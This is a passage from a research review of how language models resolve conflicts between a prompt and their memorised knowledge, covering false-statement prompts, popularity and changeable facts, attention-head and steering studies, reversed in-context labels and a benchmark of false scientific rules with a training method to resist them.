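Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tries to reconcile these results. The paper distinguishes a prompt with only a document, a prompt in which the model's own answer competes with the document, and a prompt that specifies which source to use. (It gives Longpre and colleagues' result as 47% over seven models, which doesn't match the figures in their paper.)

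The experiments used 450 questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about films, books, people and similar subjects. For each question, Jeripity Venkata wrote a one-sentence false statement, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. The prompts were very short:

| Condition | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| Question alone | [question] |
| Statement alone | [false statement] [question] |
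| Reminder | You said "[first answer]". Now: [false statement] [question] |
| Own answer first | The conversation already contains the question and the model's answer. The new message is "New source disagrees.", then [false statement] [question] |
| Document only | Based ONLY on document. [false statement] Q: [question] |
| Own knowledge | Use your own knowledge. [false statement] Q: [question] |

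The last two are abbreviations. The full own-knowledge prompt also warned that the document might contain errors and told the model not to use it. Jeripity Venkata ran these two conditions on 100 questions instead of 450. The models gave the false answer this often:

| | Statement alone | Reminder | Own answer first | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
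| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

With the document-only prompt, all five models followed the false statement 100% of the time.

The first column is less alarming than it looks, because a statement followed directly by a question about it reads like a comprehension exercise, and nothing in the prompt asks whether the statement is true. The models also often had no correct answer to override, since they answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly without a statement. The results do show that a false statement can change a model's answer without being a long, fluent passage. A bare sentence works much better than a passage with a swapped name, perhaps because it has no leftover clues to the original name.

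Claude was 14 points less likely to follow the statement after giving its own answer first. Jeripity Venkata attributes such drops to the structure of the conversation, since merely reminding Claude or GPT-5.5 of an earlier answer had less effect. But only the own-answer-first prompt includes a phrase about a new source disagreeing, and that phrase alone might make a model more careful. Adding it to the reminder would have separated the two explanations. DeepSeek's large drop is harder to interpret because the model gave neither answer in 25.5% of these cases.

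Jeripity Venkata calls the wording of the task the most powerful variable in the study. This is true of four of the models, but not of DeepSeek. Its results differ by 29.2 points between the two task prompts, while following fell by 42.6 points between the statement-alone and own-answer-first conditions. Because the own-knowledge prompt tells the model to disregard the document, the effect of wording partly measures obedience to instructions. The result is still useful because it shows that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini can nearly always ignore a false statement in a document when told to.

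The paper suggests that developers could use this as a defence, by telling a model to check unverified claims against its own knowledge. Nobody has tested how well that works against a deliberate attack, and it would also make the model reject true corrections. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before that final would still name Argentina as the holder if it relied on its own knowledge.

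### How much depends on the wording

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, on plain-text prompts without chat formatting, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". With this question, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it did so 95.0% of the time. "Of course" usually introduces something everybody knows, so it reasonably cues the well-known answer. But because rewording the prompt can change the result by 95 points, a result from one wording is weak evidence of a model's general tendency to trust its prompt.

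Replacing the one-line falsehood with a fluent supporting passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow it, by a median of 19 points. This supports Xie and colleagues' finding on a much wider range of models. However, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older open model. In many newer models, the same text lowered the share by up to 38.8 points. Extra text can therefore affect answers regardless of what it says, but only a passage supporting the claim had a consistent effect.

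In the Pythia models, stating the falsehood twice instead of once raised the share of false answers to between 85% and 97%.

In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, larger models tended to rely more on memory, though the strength of this trend varied a lot between model families. T5 had shown the same trend in 2021, when the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Part of the trend arises because small models often don't know the right answer. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors in the test, even when they were shown no false statement.

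### Popular facts

A fact that appears often in the training text should be harder to override. Jeripity Venkata tested this by using monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each question's subject was. In the own-answer-first condition, Claude followed the false statement for 95.3% of the least popular third of the questions and 71.7% of the most popular third. For Llama, the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%. When the false statement stood alone, only Llama showed a clear difference.

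The paper fits a logistic regression to these answers. If $p$ is the probability that the model follows the false statement and $v$ is the number of page views,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta \log(v+1).$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Adding one unit to the logged page views adds $\beta$ to it, which multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = -0.38$, the figure for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek,

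$$e^{-0.38} \approx 0.68,$$

so the odds of following the statement fall by about 32% per unit. For the model with the largest coefficient, Gemini, they fall by 40%.

A 32% fall in the odds isn't a fall of 32 percentage points. Suppose that a model follows the statement 90% of the time for some obscure subject. If the logarithm is the natural one, a unit means 2.7 times as many page views, and the probability changes like this:

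| Page views, compared with the obscure subject | Odds of following | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9.0 to 1 | 90% |
| 2.7 times | 6.2 to 1 | 86% |
| 20 times | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |
| 148 times | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |

Jeripity Venkata doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but the natural logarithm fits the reported rates better. With base 10, one unit would mean ten times as many views, and the effect would be too weak to produce the drop from 95.3% to 71.7%.

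The regression doesn't control for whether the model already knew the answer. Models probably know more about popular subjects, so popularity may matter mainly because it separates facts the model knows from those it guesses. In the reminder condition, Llama followed the false statement 83.0% of the time when its original answer was wrong and 56.6% when it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Gemini's coefficient is also less reliable than the others, because Gemini followed the false statement for 94.5% of even the most popular questions.

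GPT-5.5 followed the false statement 71.0% of the time for the most popular questions and 94.6% of the time for the least popular. The paper's discussion of safety incorrectly gives the 94.6% rate for well-known facts, so it overstates how easily GPT-5.5 is misled about them.

Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each country's name occurs in ordinary text, and found that 17 of their 31 models relied clearly more on memory for countries that are mentioned more often. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern, possibly because it was trained on so much text that it learned even rarely mentioned countries well.

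### Facts that change

Corrections matter most for facts that change, such as who holds an office. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found that these are the facts on which models follow the prompt least. They compared 2,500 questions about fixed facts with 2,495 about changeable ones and 694 about disputed ones, using passages from Wikipedia, some with the answer replaced. They counted a model as persuaded if it gave the passage's answer but had not given that answer without the passage:

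| | Fixed | Changeable | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

Their explanation is that the training text contains several competing answers to a question whose answer has changed, and the prompt has to overcome them all. It isn't obvious why several weak answers should be harder to displace than one strong one. The models also seldom repeated their original answer. Llama 2 gave the same answer with and without the passage in only 9.4% of the changeable cases and 6.2% of the fixed ones. Most of the gap between 78.4% and 61.0% must therefore have another cause, such as the model giving a third answer.

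The researchers also measured how much a passage changed the whole range of answers a model might give. They drew ten answers with the passage and ten without it, sorted each set into groups with the same meaning, and averaged the differences between the groups' probability distributions. This "coherent persuasion score" had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of times people had edited the fact on Wikidata, an open database, and 0.10 with popularity. Neither correlation is strong, since even the larger one accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

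The number of times a fact has been edited is a doubtful measure of whether it changes. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 "changeable" facts had an edit count of two, and that some edits may be corrections or different spellings. The questions include who directed a given film, which doesn't change.

Dey and colleagues also tried to explain why MuLan, another benchmark from 2024, had led to the opposite conclusion. MuLan classifies facts by type, so that a director counts as fixed and an office-holder as changeable. Its test introduces the false statement with "Imagine that" and counts how often the model adopts it. Dey and colleagues reproduced both original findings, then applied each study's measure to the other's questions. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, they got:

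| Questions | Measure | Fixed | Changeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan | MuLan | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| MuLan | DynamicQA | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| DynamicQA | DynamicQA | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DynamicQA | MuLan | 44.3% | 26.6% |

For this model, the result depends on the questions, not the measure, but other models were less consistent. The base version of Llama 2 showed almost no difference on DynamicQA's questions with MuLan's measure, and among three sizes of Gemma 3, only the middle one updated MuLan's changeable facts more easily than its fixed ones. Dey and colleagues conclude that the question is still open. MuLan's definition is closer to what people mean by a fact that changes, so the claim that such facts resist correction most is weaker than it first seems.

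Jeripity Venkata also found that the number of edits had no effect once the regression included page views, a measure of popularity. This is a weak test of changeability, because PopQA mostly asks about stable facts and the count covered every edit to a subject's entry, not just edits to the fact in question.

Artificial conflicts may also misrepresent ordinary use. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes a comparison of artificial tests with documents from real searches to check claims. The real documents rarely conflicted with a model's stored knowledge, and models disregarded the text less often than in the artificial tests. They made more use of fact-checking articles, possibly because these are assertive and direct.

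### Recall and copying inside the network

Researchers have also looked for where the two answers compete inside models. The models process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and is thought to store much of the model's knowledge.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They switched off one part at a time and measured the change in the final answer. Their results suggest three stages:

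1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add related information to each word, such as what the model knows about France.
2. Attention heads then carry the question to the last token, where the model will predict the answer.
3. In the later layers, some heads bring "Paris" to the last token by drawing on what the model has stored about France, while others copy "Rome" from the prompt.

Jin and colleagues call the first group in the third stage "memory heads" and the second "context heads". The conflict arises when both answers reach the last token. When the prompt contained one true and one false statement, GPT-2 XL chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it. This suggests that a supporting passage helps so much partly because the model can then produce the stored answer by copying as well as by recall.

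The researchers then tried to control which answer the models gave by switching off the heads that worked against the one they wanted. To find those heads, they blanked out "Rome" in the prompt, recorded each head's activity, and inserted that activity into the original run one head at a time. Across eight models, switching off the heads that worked against stored answers raised the share of those answers on a set of world capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off the heads that worked against answers from the prompt raised their share from 50.3% to 88.8%. Asking for the stored answer was much less reliable. Telling GPT-2 XL to use its memory lowered its share of stored answers from 59.2% to 12.5%, presumably because it had no instruction tuning.

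### Why changing a few heads transfers poorly

Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only the questions about capitals. In GPT-2 XL, removing them raised the share of stored answers to 97.9% on those questions, but only to 50.9% and 53.1% on two other sets, about countries and continents. In LLaMA 2 7B, the shares on those two sets were higher, at 76.9% and 90.5%.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found a more basic problem, which is that the same head can favour memory in one prompt and the context in another, even when the question is the same. In Gemma 2B, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the conflict was a single sentence, with increases of 0.11 to 0.18. When the conflict was a fluent passage instead, removing two of these heads lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13,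 which suggests that those two heads then favoured the context.

Removing several helpful heads together can also undo part of the benefit. With a fluent false passage, the probability of the stored answer started at 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. This is probably because each head works on the output of earlier layers, so removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently from when the researchers tested them separately.

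Li and colleagues' remedy uses only heads that help in every type of conflict, and it runs the model twice. The first run records what those heads produce without interference, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. This worked better than removing heads in most of their tests, including those with fluent passages.

Attention heads are only part of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies contradictions within a model's own memory, acknowledges that its interventions left the feed-forward blocks largely unexamined. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads they removed may have other useful functions, and they didn't measure how removing them affected the models' other abilities.

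Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, use activation steering instead of choosing heads. They averaged a model's internal activity over prompts in which a false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence, then subtracted the average for prompts in which it appeared in a relevant one. Adding the resulting vector to the activity at chosen words moves the model towards recall, and subtracting it moves the model towards copying. A strength of −3 was enough to induce copying, and this worked from several places in the prompt. Inducing recall took a strength of +30, worked only at the false answer itself, and made the output much less fluent.

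The researchers conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, in the sense that it took a smaller push and did less damage. But recall had the higher success rate in all three models. On PopQA, the best settings restored the stored answer in 66% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and induced copying in only 34%. The models had only one or two billion weights, and both effects were much weaker in the smallest, so the balance could be different in a large model.

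## Examples that teach reversed labels or false rules

A set of demonstrations can contradict general knowledge, such as the meaning of a word or a law of physics, whereas a document usually contradicts one stored fact at a time. This is possible because a model can infer a rule from the examples and apply it to cases that aren't in the prompt. Researchers first studied this with reversed labels, and more recently with false scientific rules.

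### Reversed labels and model size

The best-known test comes from Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. In its sentiment version, the prompt marks praise as negative and complaints as positive, as in these invented examples:

> Input: Best bread in the city. Output: Negative
>
> Input: The soup was cold and nobody apologised. Output: Positive
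>
> Input: The whole evening was a delight. Output:

A model that has learned the reversed rule answers "Negative", while one that relies on the usual meaning of the words answers "Positive".

The researchers used six tasks with two possible answers each, including hate speech detection and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt had 16 examples per class. They reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt, from none to all, but always scored the model's answers against the original labels. Guessing gives 50%, so a score well below 50% shows that the model followed the reversal. A model that normally scores 80% would score 20% if it reversed every answer.

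The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with fully reversed ones. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about five sixths of the maximum expected. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy changed fairly little and often did not drop below 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of labels, which is surprising because large models presumably know those meanings better.

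It is less clear that size itself is responsible. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about chance, so the researchers classed it as a "small" model. They also did not know the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models they tested. PaLM provides better evidence because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) had the same training data.

Instruction tuning made PaLM less likely to follow reversed labels. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, never scored below chance, even when every label in the prompt was reversed. But it was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, scoring 9.6 points higher at 8 billion weights. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have improved learning from examples, but increased the model's reliance on the usual meanings of words even more. This may not hold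 for every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, followed reversed labels readily.

Almost every model did better with arbitrary labels than with reversed ones, and for one medium-sized model the gap reached 74 points on film reviews. Such a model can learn to pair inputs with labels in a new way, but has trouble when the labels already mean something else.

### A theory of the size effect

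Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, tried to explain the pattern mathematically. They analysed two very simplified networks. One of them predicts a number from examples, and its size, $r$, is the number of input features it can use. They proved that the best network of size $r$ uses the $r$ most important features and does not use the rest. In text, important features might be words such as "positive", and unimportant ones might be words such as "just".

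Suppose that the correct answer depends only on features that a small network already covers. A larger network of size $r'$ then has an additional error of about

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\,(S + \sigma^2),$$

where $M$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $S$ is the strength of the real signal and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random error in the labels. With $r = 2$, $r' = 10$, $M = 16$ and $S = 1$, the additional error is 0.5 if the labels are correct. If $\sigma^2$ is 3, it rises to 2. The larger network uses more features, so it also picks up more of the noise. Its compensation is that it can solve tasks that depend on features the small network ignores.

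Shi and colleagues also repeated the reversed-label test on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights, using 16 examples and five tasks. As they reversed more labels, the larger models' accuracy fell further, while the small models' accuracy stayed flat and was rarely worse than guessing. The effect was similar or stronger in versions without instruction tuning, consistent with the PaLM results.

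But the theory treats wrong labels as random noise, whereas a complete reversal is a different rule that every example follows. In the simplified network, reversing all the labels just reverses the sign of every prediction, whatever the network's size, because the network has no prior association between labels and inputs. The theory can therefore explain why some wrong labels harm larger models more, but not why small models resist a complete reversal, since that resistance depends on prior knowledge of what "positive" means.

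### Contrary evidence from small models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using up to eight reversed examples. The paper's main claim is that small models cannot learn reversed labels, because their "semantic override rate" was zero in every test.

That figure is zero by definition, because the paper counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and the reversed label. No answer can match both, since a true label of "positive" becomes "negative" when reversed, so even a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero.

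The accuracy figures are more informative. For film reviews, scored against the ordinary labels, they include:

| | 8 ordinary examples | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
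| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight reversed examples, the base version of Llama partly learned the new rule, giving the reversed answer 62.6% of the time. Its instruction-tuned version was close to guessing, and Gemma 3 4B mostly kept the labels' ordinary meaning. Accuracy on the ordinary labels was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped at eight examples, and Wei and colleagues had used 32. If examples add up as evidence, as in the Bayesian account of personas, eight may be too few.

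The models did worse when the new rule was more complicated than a swap. For news articles on four topics, the examples shifted every label by one place, so that world news became "sports" and sports became "business". After eight such examples, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted one 20.8%. About a third of its answers matched neither, which suggests that the examples made the model less likely to use the true labels without teaching it the new rule.

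More examples do not necessarily make models as accurate with reversed labels as with ordinary ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave models of 40 to 70 billion parameters as many examples as their context could hold. The models followed reversed labels significantly better than chance, but their accuracy levelled off below what they achieved with ordinary labels. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), examples alone also worked badly on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" swapped. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when combined with examples.

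Small models, however, readily copy labels from a prompt. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six base models with up to 8 billion weights. The models saw eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had a balanced mix of labels. Qwen3-8B still answered 42% of the dog questions correctly with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none with eight "cat" labels.

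Nonsense labels had a similar effect. When the examples used five invented labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave those five words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers. This is an override, but it differs from learning a reversed rule because the model only has to identify which words follow the colon.

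### A gradual change in balance

Newer research on models' internal workings suggests that large and small models differ in degree. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 on prompts with twelve examples, once with ordinary word labels and once with those labels swapped. They measured the margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the answer suggested by the examples to the probability of the other answer.

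Let $R$ be the pull of the examples and $P$ the pull of the words' usual meaning. With ordinary labels the two pulls agree, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other:

$$m_{\text{ordinary}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P.$$

Half the sum of the two margins gives $R$, and half the difference gives $P$.

| Qwen3 base | $R$ | $P$ | Margin with exchanged labels | Probability of following the examples at that margin |
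|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 | 53% |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 | 59% |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 | 74% |

(The last column converts the margin $m$ with $e^m/(1+e^m)$, which assumes that the model chooses one of the two labels.)

The influence of the examples and that of the words' usual meanings both grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of attention head at every size, including heads that copy labels from matching examples and heads that suppress the words' usual meanings, so the small models were not missing a component that the large ones had. Instruction tuning of the 4B model multiplied both influences by about 2.5 and left their ratio nearly unchanged, moving it from 0.88 to 0.92. It therefore did not shift the balance towards the usual meanings as clearly as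 it had in PaLM.

### Examples of a false scientific rule

Reversed labels only use a word in an odd way, but examples can also teach something false about the world. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested examples of this second kind in *When Context Misleads*. Their benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science. The questions come from 700 false theories, with five versions of each. About 200 of the theories are real pseudoscience from the internet, and the researchers wrote the other 500 in the same style.

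One prompt presents a home-made theory of force. In shortened and reworded form, it is:

> I have my own theory of mechanics, and I think it holds for real objects. An object's "motion force" is its actual average net force. It equals mass times final speed, divided by time.
>
> 2 kg, from 10 to 15 m/s in 5 s. Answer: 6
>
> 3 kg, from 4 to 12 m/s in 6 s. Answer: 6
>
> 5 kg, from 7 to 14 m/s in 2 s. Answer: 35
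>
> A real 4 kg object goes from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 s. What is its actual average net force? Answer:

The theory uses the final speed where physics uses the change in speed. The two rules give

$$F_{\text{theory}} = \frac{4 \times 18}{3} = 24\ \text{N}, \qquad F_{\text{physics}} = \frac{4 \times (18-12)}{3} = 8\ \text{N}.$$

All three examples fit the theory, but under ordinary physics their answers would have been 2, 4 and 17.5. The benchmark counts 8 as correct.

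The researchers sort each reply into Reality (it gives the true answer), Context (it gives the answer from the false rule) or Other. Their main measure leaves out the third group:

$$\text{Reality Rate} = \frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{true}} + n_{\text{false}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{true}}$ counts the Reality replies and $n_{\text{false}}$ counts the Context ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 49.57% of the time and the false one 40.43% of the time, so its Reality Rate is

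$$\frac{49.57}{49.57 + 40.43} = 55.08\%.$$

It was the only one of six leading models to choose the true answer more often than the false one:

| | Reality | Context | Other | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 10.00% | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 9.97% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 7.60% | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 8.11% | 40.67% |
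| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 10.06% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 5.20% | 13.56% |

The scoring may be slightly unfair to models that explain their answers. A program searches each reply for the two answers, and if both appear in the conclusion, it counts the later one. A reply ending "Therefore the force is 8 N, not 24 N" would count as Context. Li and colleagues checked 100 replies that contained both answers. The program agreed with human judges on all 43 replies that endorsed the false answer but on only 47 of the 54 that endorsed the true one. Seven misclassified replies out of 100 difficult ones can't explain a score of 13.56%, but could matter for models that score close to 50%.

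### Size and the effect of the examples

Li and colleagues also compared base versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On ICLEval, a separate benchmark that tests learning from valid examples, accuracy rose from 44.85% for the smallest model to 72.25% for the largest. The Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%, so the models that learned better from examples resisted false ones slightly less.

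The evidence for what the researchers call an inverse-scaling trend is weak. The rate was 27.66% at 4 billion weights and 27.51% at 8 billion, practically the same as in the smallest model, and nearly all of the fall came between 8 billion and 14 billion. It is safer to conclude that greater size did not help.

To find out which part of the prompt misled the models, the researchers removed parts of it. These are the average gains in Reality Rate for the Qwen3 base models:

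| Removed from the prompt | Gain in Reality Rate |
|---|---|
| Statement of the theory | 7.53 points |
| Examples | 29.83 points |
| Both | 43.82 points |

The examples did far more damage than the statement. This differs from ordinary flattery of a user's beliefs, which a statement alone should trigger.

With both removed, the model sees only the question, and the Reality Rate is roughly 70%. The other 30% or so of scored answers must therefore match the false theory by accident, probably because many of the theories imitate common mistakes. So some of the base models' errors come from not knowing the science. The leading commercial models probably know more of it, so ignorance should explain less of their results.

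Li and colleagues also looked for neurons in the late layers of Qwen3-4B that favoured the false answer and became more active when the prompt contained examples. Resetting the 50 strongest to their activity without examples moved the model towards the true answer, while resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. But this raised the odds of the true answer by only about 7% (a shift of 0.069 in log-odds), so most of the examples' effect must come from elsewhere in the network.

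### Training a model to judge whether a rule applies

Ordinary training on examples rewards a model for always following them. Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), a method from Li and colleagues, mixes two kinds of training prompt to try to teach a model when to stop following examples.

In the first kind, labelled $J^+$, the examples follow a rule that applies to the question. For instance, the prompt describes the examples as ordinary letter counting, and one example gives the count of "k" in "a woman is walking with a dog" as 1.

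A $J^-$ prompt contains the same question, but its examples follow a rule that doesn't apply. In the prompt, somebody has privately proposed adding 1 to every count, but the standard method is still in force. The examples use the private rule, so they give the count of "k" as 2 instead of 1. If the true count in the final question is 6, training rewards the answer 6 in both cases, although following the $J^-$ examples would give 7.

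Training adjusts the weights only to make the final answer more probable, and no label tells the model which kind of prompt it has. The loss, which training tries to reduce, combines three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-a-b)\,\mathcal{L}_{+} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{+-} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{--}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{+}$ covers single prompts with valid examples, which preserve the ordinary skill. $\mathcal{L}_{+-}$ covers pairs in which the same question appears once with a valid rule and once with an invalid one. $\mathcal{L}_{--}$ covers pairs of versions of an invalid case, which differ in the false rule, the wording or the arrangement of the examples. The weights $a$ and $b$ start at 0.05 and 0.35 and rise slightly during training. None of the benchmark's questions appear in the training data.

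The researchers compared J-ICL with two earlier methods for improving in-context learning. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks presented as examples, and Symbol Tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so that the model has to rely on the examples. These are the Reality Rates:

| | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66% | 22.89% | 26.40% | 27.43% |
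| Qwen3-8B | 27.51% | 24.26% | 9.77% | 33.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12% | 22.32% | 8.30% | 36.87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.50% | 4.28% | 20.25% | 43.33% |

MetaICL and Symbol Tuning lowered the rate of true answers in every case, sometimes drastically. J-ICL raised it in three models and did not change it in Qwen3-4B. J-ICL also raised accuracy on ICLEval by 4.9 to 6.4 points in all four models, so they had not simply learned to ignore examples. Even at the best rate, 43.33%, the model chose the false answer more often than the true one.

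The result for Qwen3-4B was flat partly because the researchers chose the settings that best preserved ordinary learning from examples. Doubling the learning rate raised the model's Reality Rate to 38.75%, but cut its ICLEval score from 73.14% to 65.29%, below the 67.21% it had before any training. Raising the share of $J^-$ material from 40% to 60% had a similar effect. The abilities measured by these two scores therefore seem to compete at this model size.

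On Qwen3-8B, the full method raised the Reality Rate from the untrained model's 27.51% to 33.95%. This gain depended on the $J^-$ prompts, without which the rate fell to 17.25%. Presenting the same prompts separately instead of in pairs lowered the rate only slightly, to 32.66%. The gain persisted when the introductory statement was reworded, but it shrank from 6.44 points with the original wording to 3.21 with the least similar wording.

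Work on much smaller networks supports the idea behind this training. Gao and Gao found an internal signal in pretrained models that makes a model use its examples. The signal depends on whether any label has appeared more than once, not on whether the rule is true. They then trained small transformers from scratch. The signal developed in all four runs that learned the task when training included prompts whose examples didn't help with the answer, but it did not develop when relying on the examples always helped. A network seems to learn when not to rely on its examples only if its training includes cases where following them is a mistake.

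### When a prompt should prevail

A model that answers 24 to the question about force may have understood the task correctly. The prompt's author believes that the theory applies to real objects, nothing marks it as false, and three examples show what to do with the numbers. People who put worked examples in a prompt nearly always want the model to follow them. The request for the "actual" force is only a weak cue to reject the theory, because the theory is supposed to define exactly that quantity.

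Li and colleagues deliberately left out explicit warnings to measure whether a model can tell from ordinary language that a rule doesn't apply to the question, for example because the rule is one person's theory and the question is about a real object. A prompt that called the theory false would test only whether the model follows instructions.

They also tested whether J-ICL had merely taught models to distrust words such as "private". They rewrote all 3,500 questions so that the rule explicitly applied and the answer from the examples was correct, describing the rule as private in one version and official in the other. The trained Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to both versions 96.77% of the time, and the share of answers that followed the examples differed by only 0.03 percentage points. This rules out a crude reaction to the word, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement, because a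 model that ignored the description of the rule would also give matching answers.

The researchers' answer is convincing about the physics, because no definition can change the net force on a real object, and anyone using the figure to design something needs 8. It is a less convincing defence of the scores. The best reply would probably give 8 and mention that the user's formula gives 24, but the benchmark counts only one answer per reply. Giving people the same prompts would help show how clear the cues are.

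How far a model should follow its prompt depends on what the question is about. Users can decide what labels mean, so a model that marks praise as "negative" when asked to is not making a factual error, and following the reversed labels in Wei and colleagues' test is a success. The same applies when a user tells a content filter to treat toxic posts as benign. A model should also follow the prompt on the rules of a particular system, such as how a company's software rounds prices, because it has no better source.

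Unlike a choice of labels, a claim about the world doesn't become true because a user states it. The prompt may still be the better source if it is more recent than the training data, as with a new president, but a law of mechanics is very unlikely to have changed. A ranking of who may give instructions doesn't settle such cases, because a user with the authority to choose labels could still be wrong about mechanics.

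Users can remove most of the ambiguity by naming the rule they want, for instance by asking for the force "according to my theory" or "according to standard physics". Clear wording like this had a large effect on most models in tests with a single contradicting statement, but users must already suspect that the two rules might disagree to think of using it.
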